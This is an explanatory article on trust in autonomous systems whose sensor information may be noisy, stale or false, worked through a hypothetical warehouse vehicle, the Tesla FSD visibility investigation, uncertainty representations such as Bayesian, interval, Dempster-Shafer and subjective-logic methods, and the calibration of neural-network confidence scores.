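# Trust in autonomous systems when sensing and information are imperfect

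## What it means to trust a machine that may be misinformed

An autonomous system is a machine or program, such as a robot vacuum cleaner or a self-driving car, that can act with little or no human supervision, though people are often part of the system. It gets information about its surroundings only indirectly, from camera images, radar echoes, stored maps and messages from other machines, and any of these can be noisy, missing, out of date or false. A system can therefore respond to its information exactly as its designers intended and still cause harm because that information was wrong.

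In a hypothetical example, a driverless vehicle carrying goods through a warehouse approaches a crossing. The air is dusty, and a fallen box may be lying in the way. The vehicle has a camera and a radar. A shift supervisor has to decide whether to let it cross on its own.

### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and assurance

Trust is the willingness to depend on an autonomous system without being certain how it will perform. Usually a person does the trusting, but a fleet-control program also depends on a vehicle that it sends down an aisle without checking on it. Trustworthiness is how well the system actually performs the task that others depend on it for, in stated conditions. Reliance is the observable act of letting the system decide or act. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (Tate, 2021), a paper for the US non-profit Institute for Defense Analyses, defines a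 system as assured when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to authorise its use in specified contexts.

Some researchers define trust as an attitude, others as a willingness. Lee and See, in their much-cited review *Trust in automation*, define it as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They also report that the most widely used definition, by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman in 1995, is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. *Trust Us* connects the two with a simple model in which a person weighs the attitude against the perceived risk to form an intention to depend. For example, a supervisor may think equally well of an autonomous vehicle on Monday and Tuesday but let it use a crossing alone only on Monday, because on Tuesday people are working just beyond the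 crossing.

Trust, trustworthiness and reliance do not always match in practice, and Lee and See collect several of the cases in which they differ. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The crew trusted the system more than its trustworthiness justified. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Trust can also fail to produce reliance, as when operators trust the automation and mean to use it but have no time to switch it on. People can also rely on a service without trusting it, as when they want a phone service enough to accept its privacy terms even though they suspect it of selling their data.

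A system can be sound, or be trusted, without assurance that it is safe. Tate observes that early civil engineers could often put up a bridge more easily than they could work out what load it would bear. Such a bridge might have been sound, but nobody could show it. He also describes how American Airlines, when it returned the Boeing 737 Max to service, publicised that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. That may have reassured passengers, but it gave a regulator no evidence that the aircraft was safe.

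Some definitions of trustworthiness cover much more than performance. *Update Opacity* (2026) distinguishes reliability, meaning correct functioning over time, from a wider notion in European policy and related standards that adds transparency, accountability, privacy and human oversight. It quotes the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, which defines trustworthiness as the ability to "meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". Tate's definition is narrower but still includes people. The system, when used correctly, must dependably do its job well and avoid doing undesirable things, and the people who work with it must dependably use it correctly. A self-driving car that demands sudden, decisive action from a driver after hours of boredom fails the second requirement, however good its software. Bad sensor data most directly affects performance, which all these definitions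 include. If a vehicle misses boxes in dust, its maker's openness about the problem does not make it safe to depend on, though that openness may well help the supervisor decide when to keep the vehicle out of the crossing.

### What the trusting party gives up

To trust is to make oneself vulnerable to someone else's performance, which always involves some uncertainty. One argument in the psychology of human-robot interaction is that trusting also creates uncertainty. People who trust give up, at least for a while, the right to watch the other party continuously and hold it to account for every step, so the other party gains discretion over how it does the job. On this account, they accept more uncertainty about how the job is done because they expect to be surer of the result. The trade is worth making only if the new uncertainty is easier to live with than the old and the benefit covers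 the risk.

Total surveillance therefore replaces trust. A supervisor who watches a video feed of every approach with a thumb on the stop button is doing the vehicle's checking for it. Conversely, Lee and See describe trust as taking over from supervision where direct observation is impractical. Mayer and his colleagues, however, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable whether or not one can monitor the other party. A supervisor can therefore have a stop button and still trust the vehicle, but not if they use the button as a substitute for the vehicle's own judgement.

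The trade can go wrong in an important way when the machine is misinformed. Trust truly reduces uncertainty about outcomes only if the machine is trustworthy; the crew of the Royal Majesty presumably felt sure of their position throughout. The machine's information about its surroundings is part of the means, which the trusting party has agreed not to inspect. A supervisor who has handed over the crossing no longer looks at the camera image, and so won't notice if dust has blanked out half of it.

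Machines are somewhat easier to supervise than employees because a vehicle can log every reading it takes, while an employer cannot record everything an employee perceives. But if nobody reads the log until after a collision, it doesn't help the supervisor at the moment of crossing. In practice, the supervisor has to choose a few things to check and decide when to check them.

### How information fails

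"Imperfect information" covers several different faults. At the crossing they might look like this:

- Readings scatter at random. The radar scans the same empty floor twice and returns two slightly different echoes. This is noise.
- Part of the scene lies in a blind spot. A shelf hides one corner of the crossing, and the missing data can easily pass for an empty floor.
- The information arrives late. The warehouse map was right at six o'clock, and the box fell at five past.
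- Two sources conflict: the camera image shows a clear crossing while the radar picks up an object.
- Someone deceives the system, for instance by sending a forged all-clear over the warehouse network.
- What happens is something nobody listed. The designers planned for boxes, and the obstacle is a pool of oil. With complex software even the programmers commonly do not know every way in which it can fail.

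Different flaws in a machine's information need different remedies. Averaging many readings reduces noise, but it doesn't fix a blind spot or correct a forged message, however many times the message is repeated. A second sensor may cover the blind spot, but it may also conflict with the first, and people tend to react worse to sources that disagree than to sources that are vague.

### Chance, ignorance and changed conditions

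These faults involve two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance variation, and more data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model could reduce it. If engineers have tested the camera on only a handful of boxes in dust, their uncertainty about how often it finds a box in such air is epistemic, because they could learn the rate from further tests. Even if they knew the rate precisely, they would still face aleatoric uncertainty about whether the camera will find the next box, because the dust swirls differently each time.

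The line between random and predictable variation depends on what one can measure. An instrument that tracked the density of the dust along the camera's line of sight might make some of the apparently random variation predictable. The distinction is still useful for deciding whether to spend money on more testing or to accept the variation and plan around it.

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was built or tested on and those it meets in use. For example, a camera may be tested in clear air and then used in dust. The test result is still valid for clear air, but a supervisor who sees only the result, without the conditions it applies to, has no reason to doubt it when the camera is in dust. Further testing in clear air would make the result more precise but would not show how well the camera works in dust.

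A real case closely resembles the crossing. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that a human driver must supervise, since October 2024. FSD relies on cameras alone. Tesla began moving away from combined cameras and radar in mid-2021 and introduced software meant to detect when the cameras' view had degraded. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes investigators reviewed, the system either failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, such as glare and airborne obscurants, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's own analysis suggested that a later update to the detection software might have affected three of the nine.

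NHTSA moved the case to a more detailed engineering analysis in March 2026, but the defect is still only alleged. The count may also be low, because NHTSA believes gaps in Tesla's internal data could have led to under-reporting. Whether this was distribution shift in the strict sense depends on how much glare and dust Tesla had included in developing and testing the system. The failure of trust is easier to see, because drivers kept relying on the system when it became less trustworthy from one stretch of road to the next. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July, they may not have known that their cars had met conditions that impaired the system, or that they had to step in.

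### Whether a number can hold trust

Many philosophers would say that the discussion so far has not been about trust. On Annette Baier's account, trusting people means relying on their good will towards us rather than on their dependable habits. For Russell Hardin, trust requires believing that the other person's interests encapsulate our own. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) applies both views to AI systems and notes that such systems have no good will towards anyone and no motive to act in our interests, so they appear to be the wrong sort of thing to trust as we trust a doctor. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) records a continuing dispute over whether trust is simply reliance or something more, and finds it unclear what "trusting" an AI could mean beyond relying on it.

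A related objection, which does not rely on good will, is that trust depends on who is trusting, with what, and in which circumstances. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) reports that philosophy and psychology agree that one party may trust another with one task but not with the next. Tate goes further and denies that there is an objective trust that is the same for all observers. Passengers, insurers and regulators want different things from a self-driving car and find different evidence persuasive. If trust is a relationship of this kind, a label on the warehouse vehicle reading "trust: 93%" would be meaningless.

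An engineer may want to express trustworthiness as a number. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the user's trust in a system from the system's objective trustworthiness, and both from the context in which they meet. It notes that trustworthiness can be described as the probability that a system holds some established property. Such a probability makes sense once the task, conditions and period are specified, such as the probability that this vehicle gets through this crossing without hitting a box, in dust, over one shift. In clear air, or with new software installed halfway through the shift, the probability would be a different one. NHTSA similarly asks Tesla for the maximum distances at which its system detects and classifies objects, with separate figures for clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare.

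The reply works because it treats the number as a measure of the machine's performance, not of trust. The supervisor's willingness to depend on the machine is a separate matter. The number also does not determine what level of performance is enough. Tate points out that a regulator protecting the public may tolerate less risk of injury than a manufacturer does, and that each claim needs evidence, a stated audience and a stated level of confidence. A structured argument called a safety case can set these out. The reply is weaker for qualities such as fairness, for which Chance and colleagues find standards lacking or immature. The philosophers' point about good will also has some force, but it probably applies better to the people who choose the vehicle's thresholds and decide what to disclose about its tests.

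### The crossing in figures

The warehouse and its figures are invented. A box blocks the crossing 5% of the time. This is the base rate, the probability of a blockage before anyone considers the evidence at hand. The two sensors perform as follows, where a false alarm is a report of a box when the crossing is clear.

| Sensor and air | Boxes found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, clear air | 98% | 2% |
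| Camera, dust | 7 in 10 trials | 5% |
| Radar, any air | 90% | 10% |

A collision costs 50 units. Any stop costs 1 unit, whether or not there turns out to be a box.

Unlike the other figures, the camera's detection figure in dust is a count from only ten trials, so the camera's long-run rate in dust could be noticeably better or worse than seven in ten. The figures also do not show whether the camera and the radar tend to miss the same boxes.

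## Choosing how to represent what the system does not know

At the crossing, the warehouse vehicle's camera reports that the way is clear. Its software has to turn that report into a statement about the box before anyone can decide what to do. The simplest such statement is a single probability. Engineers can also use forms that show how much evidence supports the probability, but these require more assumptions or give less definite answers.

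### A single probability and the belief state

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. The revised probability of a hypothesis is the probability that the hypothesis and the evidence occur together, divided by the total probability of the evidence.

A box blocks the crossing on 5% of approaches, and in clear air the camera misses 2% of boxes. The camera therefore reports "clear" with a box present on 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001 of approaches, and with the crossing empty on 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931. Given a "clear" report, the chance of a box is 0.001 ÷ 0.932, or about 0.1%. In dust, if the camera's long-run detection rate is exactly 7 in 10, the two products are 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015 and 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. The chance of a box after a "clear" report is then about 1.6%, roughly fifteen times the chance in clear air.

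A belief state applies this to all of the system's uncertainties at once. It is a probability distribution over the situations the system may be in, given all it has observed. If the vehicle cannot detect whether the air is dusty, its belief state covers four situations: box or no box, in dust or in clear air. If it assigns dust a 50% probability, the probability of a box after a "clear" report is about 0.9%, between the two earlier answers.

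The software updates a belief state in two steps. It first adjusts the distribution for what may have changed since the last reading, such as a box falling or someone moving one. It then applies Bayes' rule to the new reading, with the adjusted distribution as the starting point. If the underlying model is right, the system can discard its old readings, because the belief state already holds everything they imply about the present. For example, suppose the camera reports "clear" twice in dust. If its two errors are independent, the chance of a box falls to about 0.5%. If the same plume of dust would hide the box both times, the second report adds almost no information and the chance stays near 1.6%.

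The method needs a probability for every quantity in the model and a list of every situation worth considering. If nobody lists a pool of oil, the system assigns it no probability. The list also grows quickly with the number of quantities. A floor of 100 squares, each either blocked or clear, has 2^100 possible layouts, so practical systems approximate.

A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. The 1.6% would be the same whether engineers had seen 7 finds in 10 trials or 700 in 1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) distinguishes the balance of evidence, meaning which way it points, from its weight, meaning how much of it there is. For example, heads gets a probability of one half both for a coin that has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses and for a coin that nobody has ever tossed.

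### A distribution over probabilities

A system can show the weight of evidence by treating the detection rate as unknown and spreading probability over its possible values. The usual choice for a rate is the Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its mean is α ÷ (α + β), and the curve narrows as the parameters grow.

Engineers can start with the flat curve Beta(1, 1), which treats all detection rates as equally likely. They then add 1 to α for each box the camera finds and 1 to β for each box it misses. Seven finds in ten trials give Beta(8, 4), with a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.13. Seven hundred finds in a thousand give Beta(701, 301), with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of about 0.014. The camera found 70% of the boxes in both tests, but the standard deviation is much smaller after the longer one.

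For a single approach to the crossing, however, only the mean affects the answer. The chance of a box after a "clear" report is about 1.8% with ten trials and 1.6% with a thousand, and the small gap arises because the flat starting curve pulls the ten-trial mean towards one half. The spread matters when a question covers more than one approach. Suppose two boxes lie in the vehicle's path on different days. The probability that the camera misses both is about 12.8% on the ten-trial curve and 9.0% on the thousand-trial curve. The first miss is evidence that the camera may be worse than the engineers thought, and it changes their estimate more after ten trials than after a thousand.

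The same effect appears when engineers run one more trial. A miss lowers the mean from 0.67 to 0.62 after ten trials but hardly changes it after a thousand. Philosophers call this resistance to new evidence "resiliency", and defenders of precise probabilities say it is how their theory represents the weight of evidence.

Someone has to choose the starting curve, called the prior, and that choice can determine the answer when there are few trials. The trials counted must also take place in conditions like those at the crossing.

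### Interval probabilities

Engineers who do not want to choose a prior can report lower and upper bounds on the detection rate. The Clopper-Pearson method is a common way to calculate these bounds from counts. For a camera with seven finds in ten trials, the lower bound is the detection rate at which it would have only a 2.5% chance of seven or more finds, and the upper bound is the rate at which it would have only a 2.5% chance of seven or fewer. This gives a 95% range of about 35% to 93%. Using each bound in Bayes' rule gives a chance of a box between about 0.4% and 3.5%. With 700 finds in 1,000 trials, the range for the detection rate narrows to about 67% to 73%, and the range for the chance of a box narrows to about 1.5% to 1.8%.

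| Dust trials | 95% range for detection rate | Chance of a box after "clear" |
|---|---|---|
| 7 finds in 10 | 35% to 93% | 0.4% to 3.5% |
| 700 finds in 1,000 | 67% to 73% | 1.5% to 1.8% |

The true value could lie outside these limits. The 95% describes the method. Over many repeated experiments, at least 95% of the ranges it produces contain the true rate. The calculation also treats the 5% base rate and the 5% false-alarm rate as exact, so a supervisor who doubted those too would need a wider interval.

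Intervals can also arise when every individual figure is precise. In dust, the camera misses 30% of boxes and the radar misses 10%. If nobody knows whether they miss the same boxes, the share that both miss could be anywhere from 0% to 10%.

The general theory starts with a set of probability distributions, often called a credal set. The bounds for an event are the lowest and highest probabilities that any distribution in the set gives it. Software that stores only these bounds can lose information that the set contains. *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* (Halpern, 2018) gives an example with a bag of 100 red, blue and yellow marbles. In one version, the bag holds at most 50 blue marbles and at most 50 yellow ones. In another, it holds equal numbers of blue and yellow. Both versions give the same bounds for every event, so the probability of blue is between 0 and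 one half in each. But if someone draws a marble and announces that it is not red, the probability of blue becomes exactly one half in the equal-numbers version and anywhere from 0 to 1 in the other.

The usual way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to every member, but this can make an interval wider, an effect called dilation. Halpern illustrates it with an old puzzle about three prisoners, a, b and c. One will be pardoned by lot and the other two executed, so a starts with a one-third chance of a pardon. He asks the jailer to name another prisoner who will be executed, and the jailer truthfully names b. If a is the one pardoned, the jailer could have named either b or c, and a does not know how the jailer chooses in that case. His chance of a pardon now lies anywhere between 0 and one half, and the same would be true if the jailer had named c. The interval widens because the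 meaning of a report depends on how its source decides what to report. Dilation undermines a useful result for precise probabilities, that free information never has a negative expected value.

Intervals can also fail to narrow when they should. Suppose a coin lands heads either one-third or two-thirds of the time, and it has come up heads in 66 of 99 tosses. Applying Bayes' rule to each possibility separately leaves both in place, so the probability of heads on the next toss is still "one-third or two-thirds". If the two possibilities start with equal probability, the same tosses favour two-thirds by more than eight billion to one. Halpern calls the failure to learn from such evidence perhaps the most serious weakness of the approach, and describes a repair that discards any distribution under which the observations were much less probable than under the best-fitting one. The Clopper-Pearson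 calculation avoids this problem because engineers recompute the range from the full count each time.

Complete ignorance is harder to reduce with evidence. If the supervisor allowed the base rate of boxes to be anything from 0% to 100%, a "clear" report from the camera would still leave the chance of a box anywhere in that range. Peter Walley, whose 1991 book gave the field its name, accepted this as the natural result of assuming nothing and suggested starting with bounds slightly inside those extremes.

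### Set-membership estimates

Some sensors come with a limit on their error but no reliable information about how often errors of each size occur. A set-membership estimate uses only the limit. It rules out every state of the world that conflicts with a reading and does not rank the rest.

Suppose a rangefinder's error never exceeds 10 centimetres. A reading of 4.00 metres puts an object between 3.90 and 4.10 metres away. A second reading of 4.15 metres puts it between 4.05 and 4.25. Only the overlap, from 4.05 to 4.10, is consistent with both. If the object may have moved by up to 5 centimetres between the readings, the software first widens the old range by that much at each end, and the overlap then runs from 4.05 to 4.15. In two or three dimensions the exact region becomes complicated, so programs usually enclose it in a simpler shape such as a box or an ellipsoid. This shape is larger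 than necessary, which is safe but may leave the vehicle less room to move.

The guarantee is only as reliable as the error limit. A single reading with an error above the limit can remove the true position from the set, and later calculations cannot restore it. Sometimes the fault can be detected. For example, a third reading of 4.30 metres would leave no overlap, which would prove that the limit is wrong, that the object moved further than the engineers allowed, or that the rangefinder picked up a different object.

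The method is of little use for the camera at the crossing. Because the camera sometimes misses boxes, a "clear" report does not rule out a box, and both possibilities stay in the set. The method treats a camera that misses one box in fifty the same as a camera that misses every other box. It would suit the radar's distance measurements much better if the radar's maker could guarantee a limit on their error.

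### Belief and plausibility

*Introduction to belief functions* (Denœux, 2017) presents Dempster-Shafer theory as an extension of both set-membership estimates and probability. Arthur Dempster developed its mathematics in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer turned it into a theory of evidence in 1976. An engineer using the theory distributes a total weight of 1, called mass, over sets of possibilities as well as single ones. If a radar echo shows that something large is in the way but not whether it is a box, a pallet or a person, the engineer can assign the mass for that echo to the set of all three without dividing it among them.

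The masses give each claim a belief and a plausibility. Belief is the total mass on sets that guarantee the claim. Plausibility is the total mass on sets compatible with the claim, and it equals 1 minus the belief that the claim is false.

Shafer (2016), in *Probability judgement*, explains the idea with a friend, Betty, who he thinks is reliable with probability 0.9. Betty tells him that a limb has fallen on his car. Her statement is true if she is reliable, and may be true even if she is not. Her testimony therefore justifies a belief of 0.9 that a limb fell on the car, and a belief of 0, not 0.1, that none did. The 0 means only that she has given him no reason to think that no limb fell.

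A similar reading of the camera requires the extra assumption that on 7 in 10 dusty approaches the camera works and its report is true, while on the other three its report is unrelated to what is on the floor. A "clear" report then gives a belief of 0.7 that the crossing is clear, and a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.3 that there is a box. That plausibility is far above the 1.6% given by Bayes' rule, mainly because the calculation has not yet used how rare boxes are. If engineers add the 5% base rate as a second piece of evidence, Dempster's rule for combining evidence also gives a probability of about 1.6%.

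The main drawback of Dempster-Shafer theory is that people disagree over what its numbers mean. Halpern shows that every belief function is the lower bound of some set of probabilities, so belief and plausibility can serve as an interval probability, though not every interval probability can serve as a belief function. Shafer instead treats belief as a measure of evidence. Smets (2000) complains that at least five different models go by the name Dempster-Shafer, and blames this for most of the confusion and errors in the literature. An engineer who receives a belief of 0.7 from someone else's software should find out which model produced it.

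### Subjective opinions

Audun Jøsang's subjective logic applies the same idea to questions with two answers and adds a base rate. A subjective opinion about a statement consists of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which sum to one, and a base rate a. In Jøsang's *Belief Calculus*, b is Shafer's belief and b + u is his plausibility.

To form an opinion from r observations in favour and s against, engineers choose a prior weight W, commonly 2 for a two-answer question, and calculate:

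- b = r ÷ (r + s + W)
- d = s ÷ (r + s + W)
- u = W ÷ (r + s + W)

An opinion on the statement "the camera will find a box in dust" consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, in that order. If the camera finds the box in 7 of 10 trials, the opinion is (0.58, 0.25, 0.17). If it finds the box in 700 of 1,000 trials, the opinion is (0.70, 0.30, 0.002). The uncertainty almost disappears, and belief and disbelief settle near the observed proportions. With no trials, the opinion is (0, 0, 1).

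Each opinion with u > 0 corresponds to a Beta distribution with α = r + aW and β = s + (1 − a)W. For a base rate of 0.5, the two opinions correspond to Beta(8, 4) and Beta(701, 301), the same curves as before. The mean of the curve is b + au, so the base rate sets how much of the uncertainty counts in the statement's favour. The counts can be recovered from an opinion with r = Wb ÷ u and s = Wd ÷ u. The base rate here is the success rate expected of the camera with boxes in dust before any trials, not the 5% rate at which a box blocks the crossing.

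The uncertainty figure, u, measures how much the prior weight still counts relative to the data, but it is easy to misread as a margin of error. For the ten-trial opinion, the range from b to b + u is 0.58 to 0.75, much narrower than the Clopper-Pearson range of 0.35 to 0.93. Going from ten trials to a thousand cuts u by a factor of more than 80 but narrows the 95% range only about tenfold. The value of u also depends on the prior weight, which is a convention. With a prior weight of 10, the same seven finds in ten trials would give (0.35, 0.15, 0.50).

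A large count does not remove every doubt either. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd and Heinemann (2026) used 2,334 detections and 106 misses to form an opinion about a program that detects traffic cones. They calculated an uncertainty of 0.0008, then added more by hand because the count did not measure the quality of the test dataset. The warehouse's engineers would face the same problem if the thousand dust trials had used the wrong kind of dust.

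Supporters value opinions chiefly because they keep uncertainty visible through a long calculation. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) attaches opinions to the claims and evidence in a safety argument and calculates how confidence in one affects confidence in another. *PaTAS* (Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues, 2025) attaches them to the inputs and internal parameters of a neural network. Its opinions are about whether a quantity rests on reliable evidence, and the output opinion is explicitly not the probability that the network's answer is correct. Operations on opinions can also behave oddly. In *Probabilistic Logic Programming with Beta-Distributed Random Variables* (2018), which calculates with opinions in a programming language, the uncertainty of a result can depend on the order in which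 the program takes its inputs.

### Does a distribution already express ignorance?

Ouattara and colleagues write that classical probability cannot represent missing knowledge, which is true of a single probability but not of a distribution over parameters. Herd and Heinemann write that subjective logic does not replace probability theory, which can represent the same uncertainty with such a distribution. The mapping between subjective logic opinions and Beta distributions supports them, because an opinion with a stated base rate and prior weight holds the same information as the corresponding Beta distribution.

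Many Bayesians go further and say that probability theory needs no additions. Judea Pearl's *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (2013), written in the late 1980s and put online much later, argues that a model that produces a probability already contains the information about how accurate that probability is. At the crossing, for example, a belief state that covers both dusty and clear air determines how much the probability of a box would change if the vehicle learned which it was. Henry Kyburg's *Higher Order Probabilities* (2013), from the same period, shows that ordinary probabilities from a larger joint distribution, such as one over both detection rates and boxes, can always replace probabilities of probabilities.

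Yet Kyburg had a good argument against single probabilities. If someone who knows nothing about a coin gives heads a probability of one half and treats the tosses as independent, they must be more than 99.9% sure that a million tosses will produce between 498,000 and 502,000 heads. Someone who knows nothing about the coin should not be that sure. A distribution over the coin's bias answers this particular objection. With a flat prior, every number of heads from zero to a million is equally likely, so the probability of a number in that range is about 0.4%.

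The opponents also object that using a flat prior assumes knowledge nobody has. A prior that is flat over the camera's detection rate is not flat over the average number of looks the camera needs to find a box, although both describe the same ability. *Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* (2013) raises the related difficulty that it is strange for people who are unsure of a probability to be certain of the probabilities they give to its possible values. Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher sympathetic to both sides, was willing to adopt a uniform distribution anyway. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, he regarded it as a precise description of his uncertainty.

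We can use the crossing to measure how much this matters. Suppose one engineer expects the camera to find half of the boxes in dust, and another expects it to find 98%, as it does in clear air. Each gives their expectation a prior weight of 2.

| Dust trials | Chance of a box, first engineer | Chance of a box, second engineer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| 7 finds in 10 | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| 700 finds in 1,000 | 1.6% | 1.6% |

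With no trials, the engineers' answers differ by a factor of more than 20 solely because their priors differ. An interval that allowed any detection rate would run from 0% to 5.2%, which at least shows how little anyone knows. After a thousand trials, the engineers agree. The objection to priors is therefore strongest for a new sensor or new conditions, and much weaker once relevant data accumulate.

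The classic case against a single distribution comes from Daniel Ellsberg in 1961. An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the rest are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that red is more probable than blue. The second implies the reverse, since yellow appears in both bets. No single probability fits both preferences. A distribution over the urn's possible contents doesn't fit them either, because only its average matters for one draw, as with the single approach to the crossing.

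Probability intervals can accommodate both choices. The probability of drawing red is exactly one-third, while that of blue is between 0 and two-thirds. The probability of "blue or yellow" is exactly two-thirds, while that of "red or yellow" is between one-third and 1. A person who picks the bet with the higher minimum probability of winning makes Ellsberg's choices.

As an argument about representation, though, this is incomplete, because the intervals produce those choices only with a cautious decision rule. A person who compared upper bounds would choose the opposite bet both times. It is also unclear how far the choices reflect a rational attitude to ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments in which the pattern was rarer than people usually assume. It also cites one explanation on which people treat the urn like a bet offered by a stranger, who probably knows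 something they don't. That reason for caution does not apply to the warehouse vehicle, because nobody is betting against it. Ellsberg's case does show that a system that maximises expected value will not avoid a poorly tested camera merely because it is poorly tested. Designers who want that behaviour have to use a cautious rule with intervals, or penalise ignorance directly.

Critics of intervals also use betting arguments. The oldest is that anyone whose odds do not behave like probabilities can be led into a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. This assumes that people must be willing to take either side of a bet at the same odds. Halpern compares an agent that uses intervals to a trader who quotes separate buying and selling prices, and notes that such an agent is just as safe from a sure loss as long as the prices form proper lower and upper probabilities.

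Adam Elga's 2010 argument against representing ignorance with intervals of probability is harder to dismiss. In his example, someone who knows nothing about a coin is offered two bets in turn. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. Each bet has an expected value somewhere between −10 and 15, so a person who uses intervals may see no reason to accept either, even though accepting both guarantees a profit of 5. Elga later conceded that some decision rules for intervals forbid refusing both bets, but critics have found that the best-known of these rules gives odd results in other cases.

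In practice the theories often agree. Shafer once tried to work out whether the concrete or the oak-floored part of his house was older, using five clues, including the footings and a neighbour's recollection. His Dempster-Shafer analysis gave a belief of 0.98 that the concrete part came first, and a Bayesian analysis gave a probability of 0.98. For the Dempster-Shafer analysis he had to judge only the strength of each clue, but for the Bayesian one he had to supply a prior probability for every possible history of the house and estimate how much more likely each clue was under one history than another. For lack of anything better, he used one of the clues to set the prior.

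A distribution can show the difference between ten trials and a thousand, as Bayesians argue, but it cannot show an absence of evidence without committing to a prior, as their critics point out. A reasonable compromise is to try several defensible priors and report the range of answers, which amounts to using an interval. The two sides still disagree about how to act when the best action varies across that range.

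### Which representation suits which evidence

| Evidence available | Representation | Result at the crossing | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful, relevant tests and a known base rate | Single probability, or a belief state where conditions change over time | Box: 0.1% in clear air, 1.6% in dust | Does not show how much testing lies behind the figure |
| Counts from trials and a prior that people can defend | Beta distribution | Detection rate in dust: Beta(8, 4) or Beta(701, 301) | The prior dominates when trials are few |
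| Few trials, or figures known only within limits | Interval probability | Box in dust: 0.4% to 3.5% | May not settle a decision, and updating can widen it |
| A firm limit on sensor error, without frequencies | Set-membership estimate | Both "box" and "clear" remain possible | One error beyond the limit can exclude the truth |
| Reports that support a group of possibilities, or that may be worthless | Belief and plausibility | Box in dust: belief 0, plausibility 0.3, before using the base rate | Needs a judgement of reliability, and its meaning is disputed |
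| Counts that feed a larger argument in which ignorance must stay visible | Subjective opinion | Camera finds a box in dust: (0.58, 0.25, 0.17) or (0.70, 0.30, 0.002) | Depends on the prior weight, and the uncertainty is not a margin of error |

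## Measuring and correcting the confidence of learned perception

The calculations so far used the camera's average detection and false-alarm rates. Its software also attaches a score to each report, which the vehicle could use to brake for a very likely box and take a second look at a doubtful one. The software is a neural network, a program whose many internal parameters engineers set by training it on labelled images. Its scores look like probabilities, but engineers should treat them as probabilities only after comparing them with what was on the floor.

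### Why a score is not the chance of being right

A network that classifies images first calculates a number, called a logit, for each possible answer. A formula called softmax then raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total. If the logits are 3.2 for "box" and 1.0 for "clear", the scores are 0.90 and 0.10. Softmax turns any two logits into positive scores that sum to one, so the fact that the scores look like probabilities is no evidence that they match how often a box is present.

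Training does not guarantee that a network's scores match how often it is right, either. It adjusts the parameters to raise the score of the correct answer on the training images. Once the network classifies nearly all of those images correctly, further training can push its scores closer to 1 without making it right more often on new images.

Like a belief state, the scores cover only the possibilities the designers listed. A network trained on "box" and "clear" must therefore split its score between those two when the camera sees a pool of oil. Paul Bogdan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, told the magazine Tech Briefs that such a network can only force a case into one of its known categories, although "I don't know" might be the safer output.

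A perception network is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that claims made at 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. In clear air, the crossing's camera correctly reports a box on 4.9% of approaches (0.05 × 0.98) and raises a false alarm on 1.9% (0.95 × 0.02). About 72% of its "box" reports are right, so the network is overconfident if it gives each of them a score of 90%.

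### Expected calibration error

To measure calibration, engineers sort a network's predictions into bins of similar confidence. For each bin, they compare the average confidence with the share of correct predictions. If a bin holds 100 detections at 90% confidence and 72 are correct, the gap is 18 percentage points.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap across all bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each:

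ECE = Σ (predictions in bin ÷ all predictions) × |accuracy in bin − confidence in bin|

Suppose a second bin holds 300 detections at 60% confidence, of which 186, or 62%, are correct. Its gap is 2 points, and the ECE is (100 × 18 + 300 × 2) ÷ 400 = 6 points, usually written as 0.06. The ECE is far below the first bin's 18-point gap because the second bin has three times as many detections and a small gap. This matters if the vehicle acts only on high-confidence reports.

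The formula also ignores whether each gap reflects overconfidence or underconfidence. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, add that ECE depends on the choice of bins and is sensitive to small test sets. For example, a perfectly calibrated network that makes only 10 detections at 90% confidence will get 7 or fewer right about 7% of the time.

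A low ECE does not make a score useful. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, point out that a program can be calibrated by giving the base rate for every input. At the crossing, such a program would report a 5% chance of a box on every approach. It would be right on average but would never help the vehicle tell a blocked crossing from a clear one.

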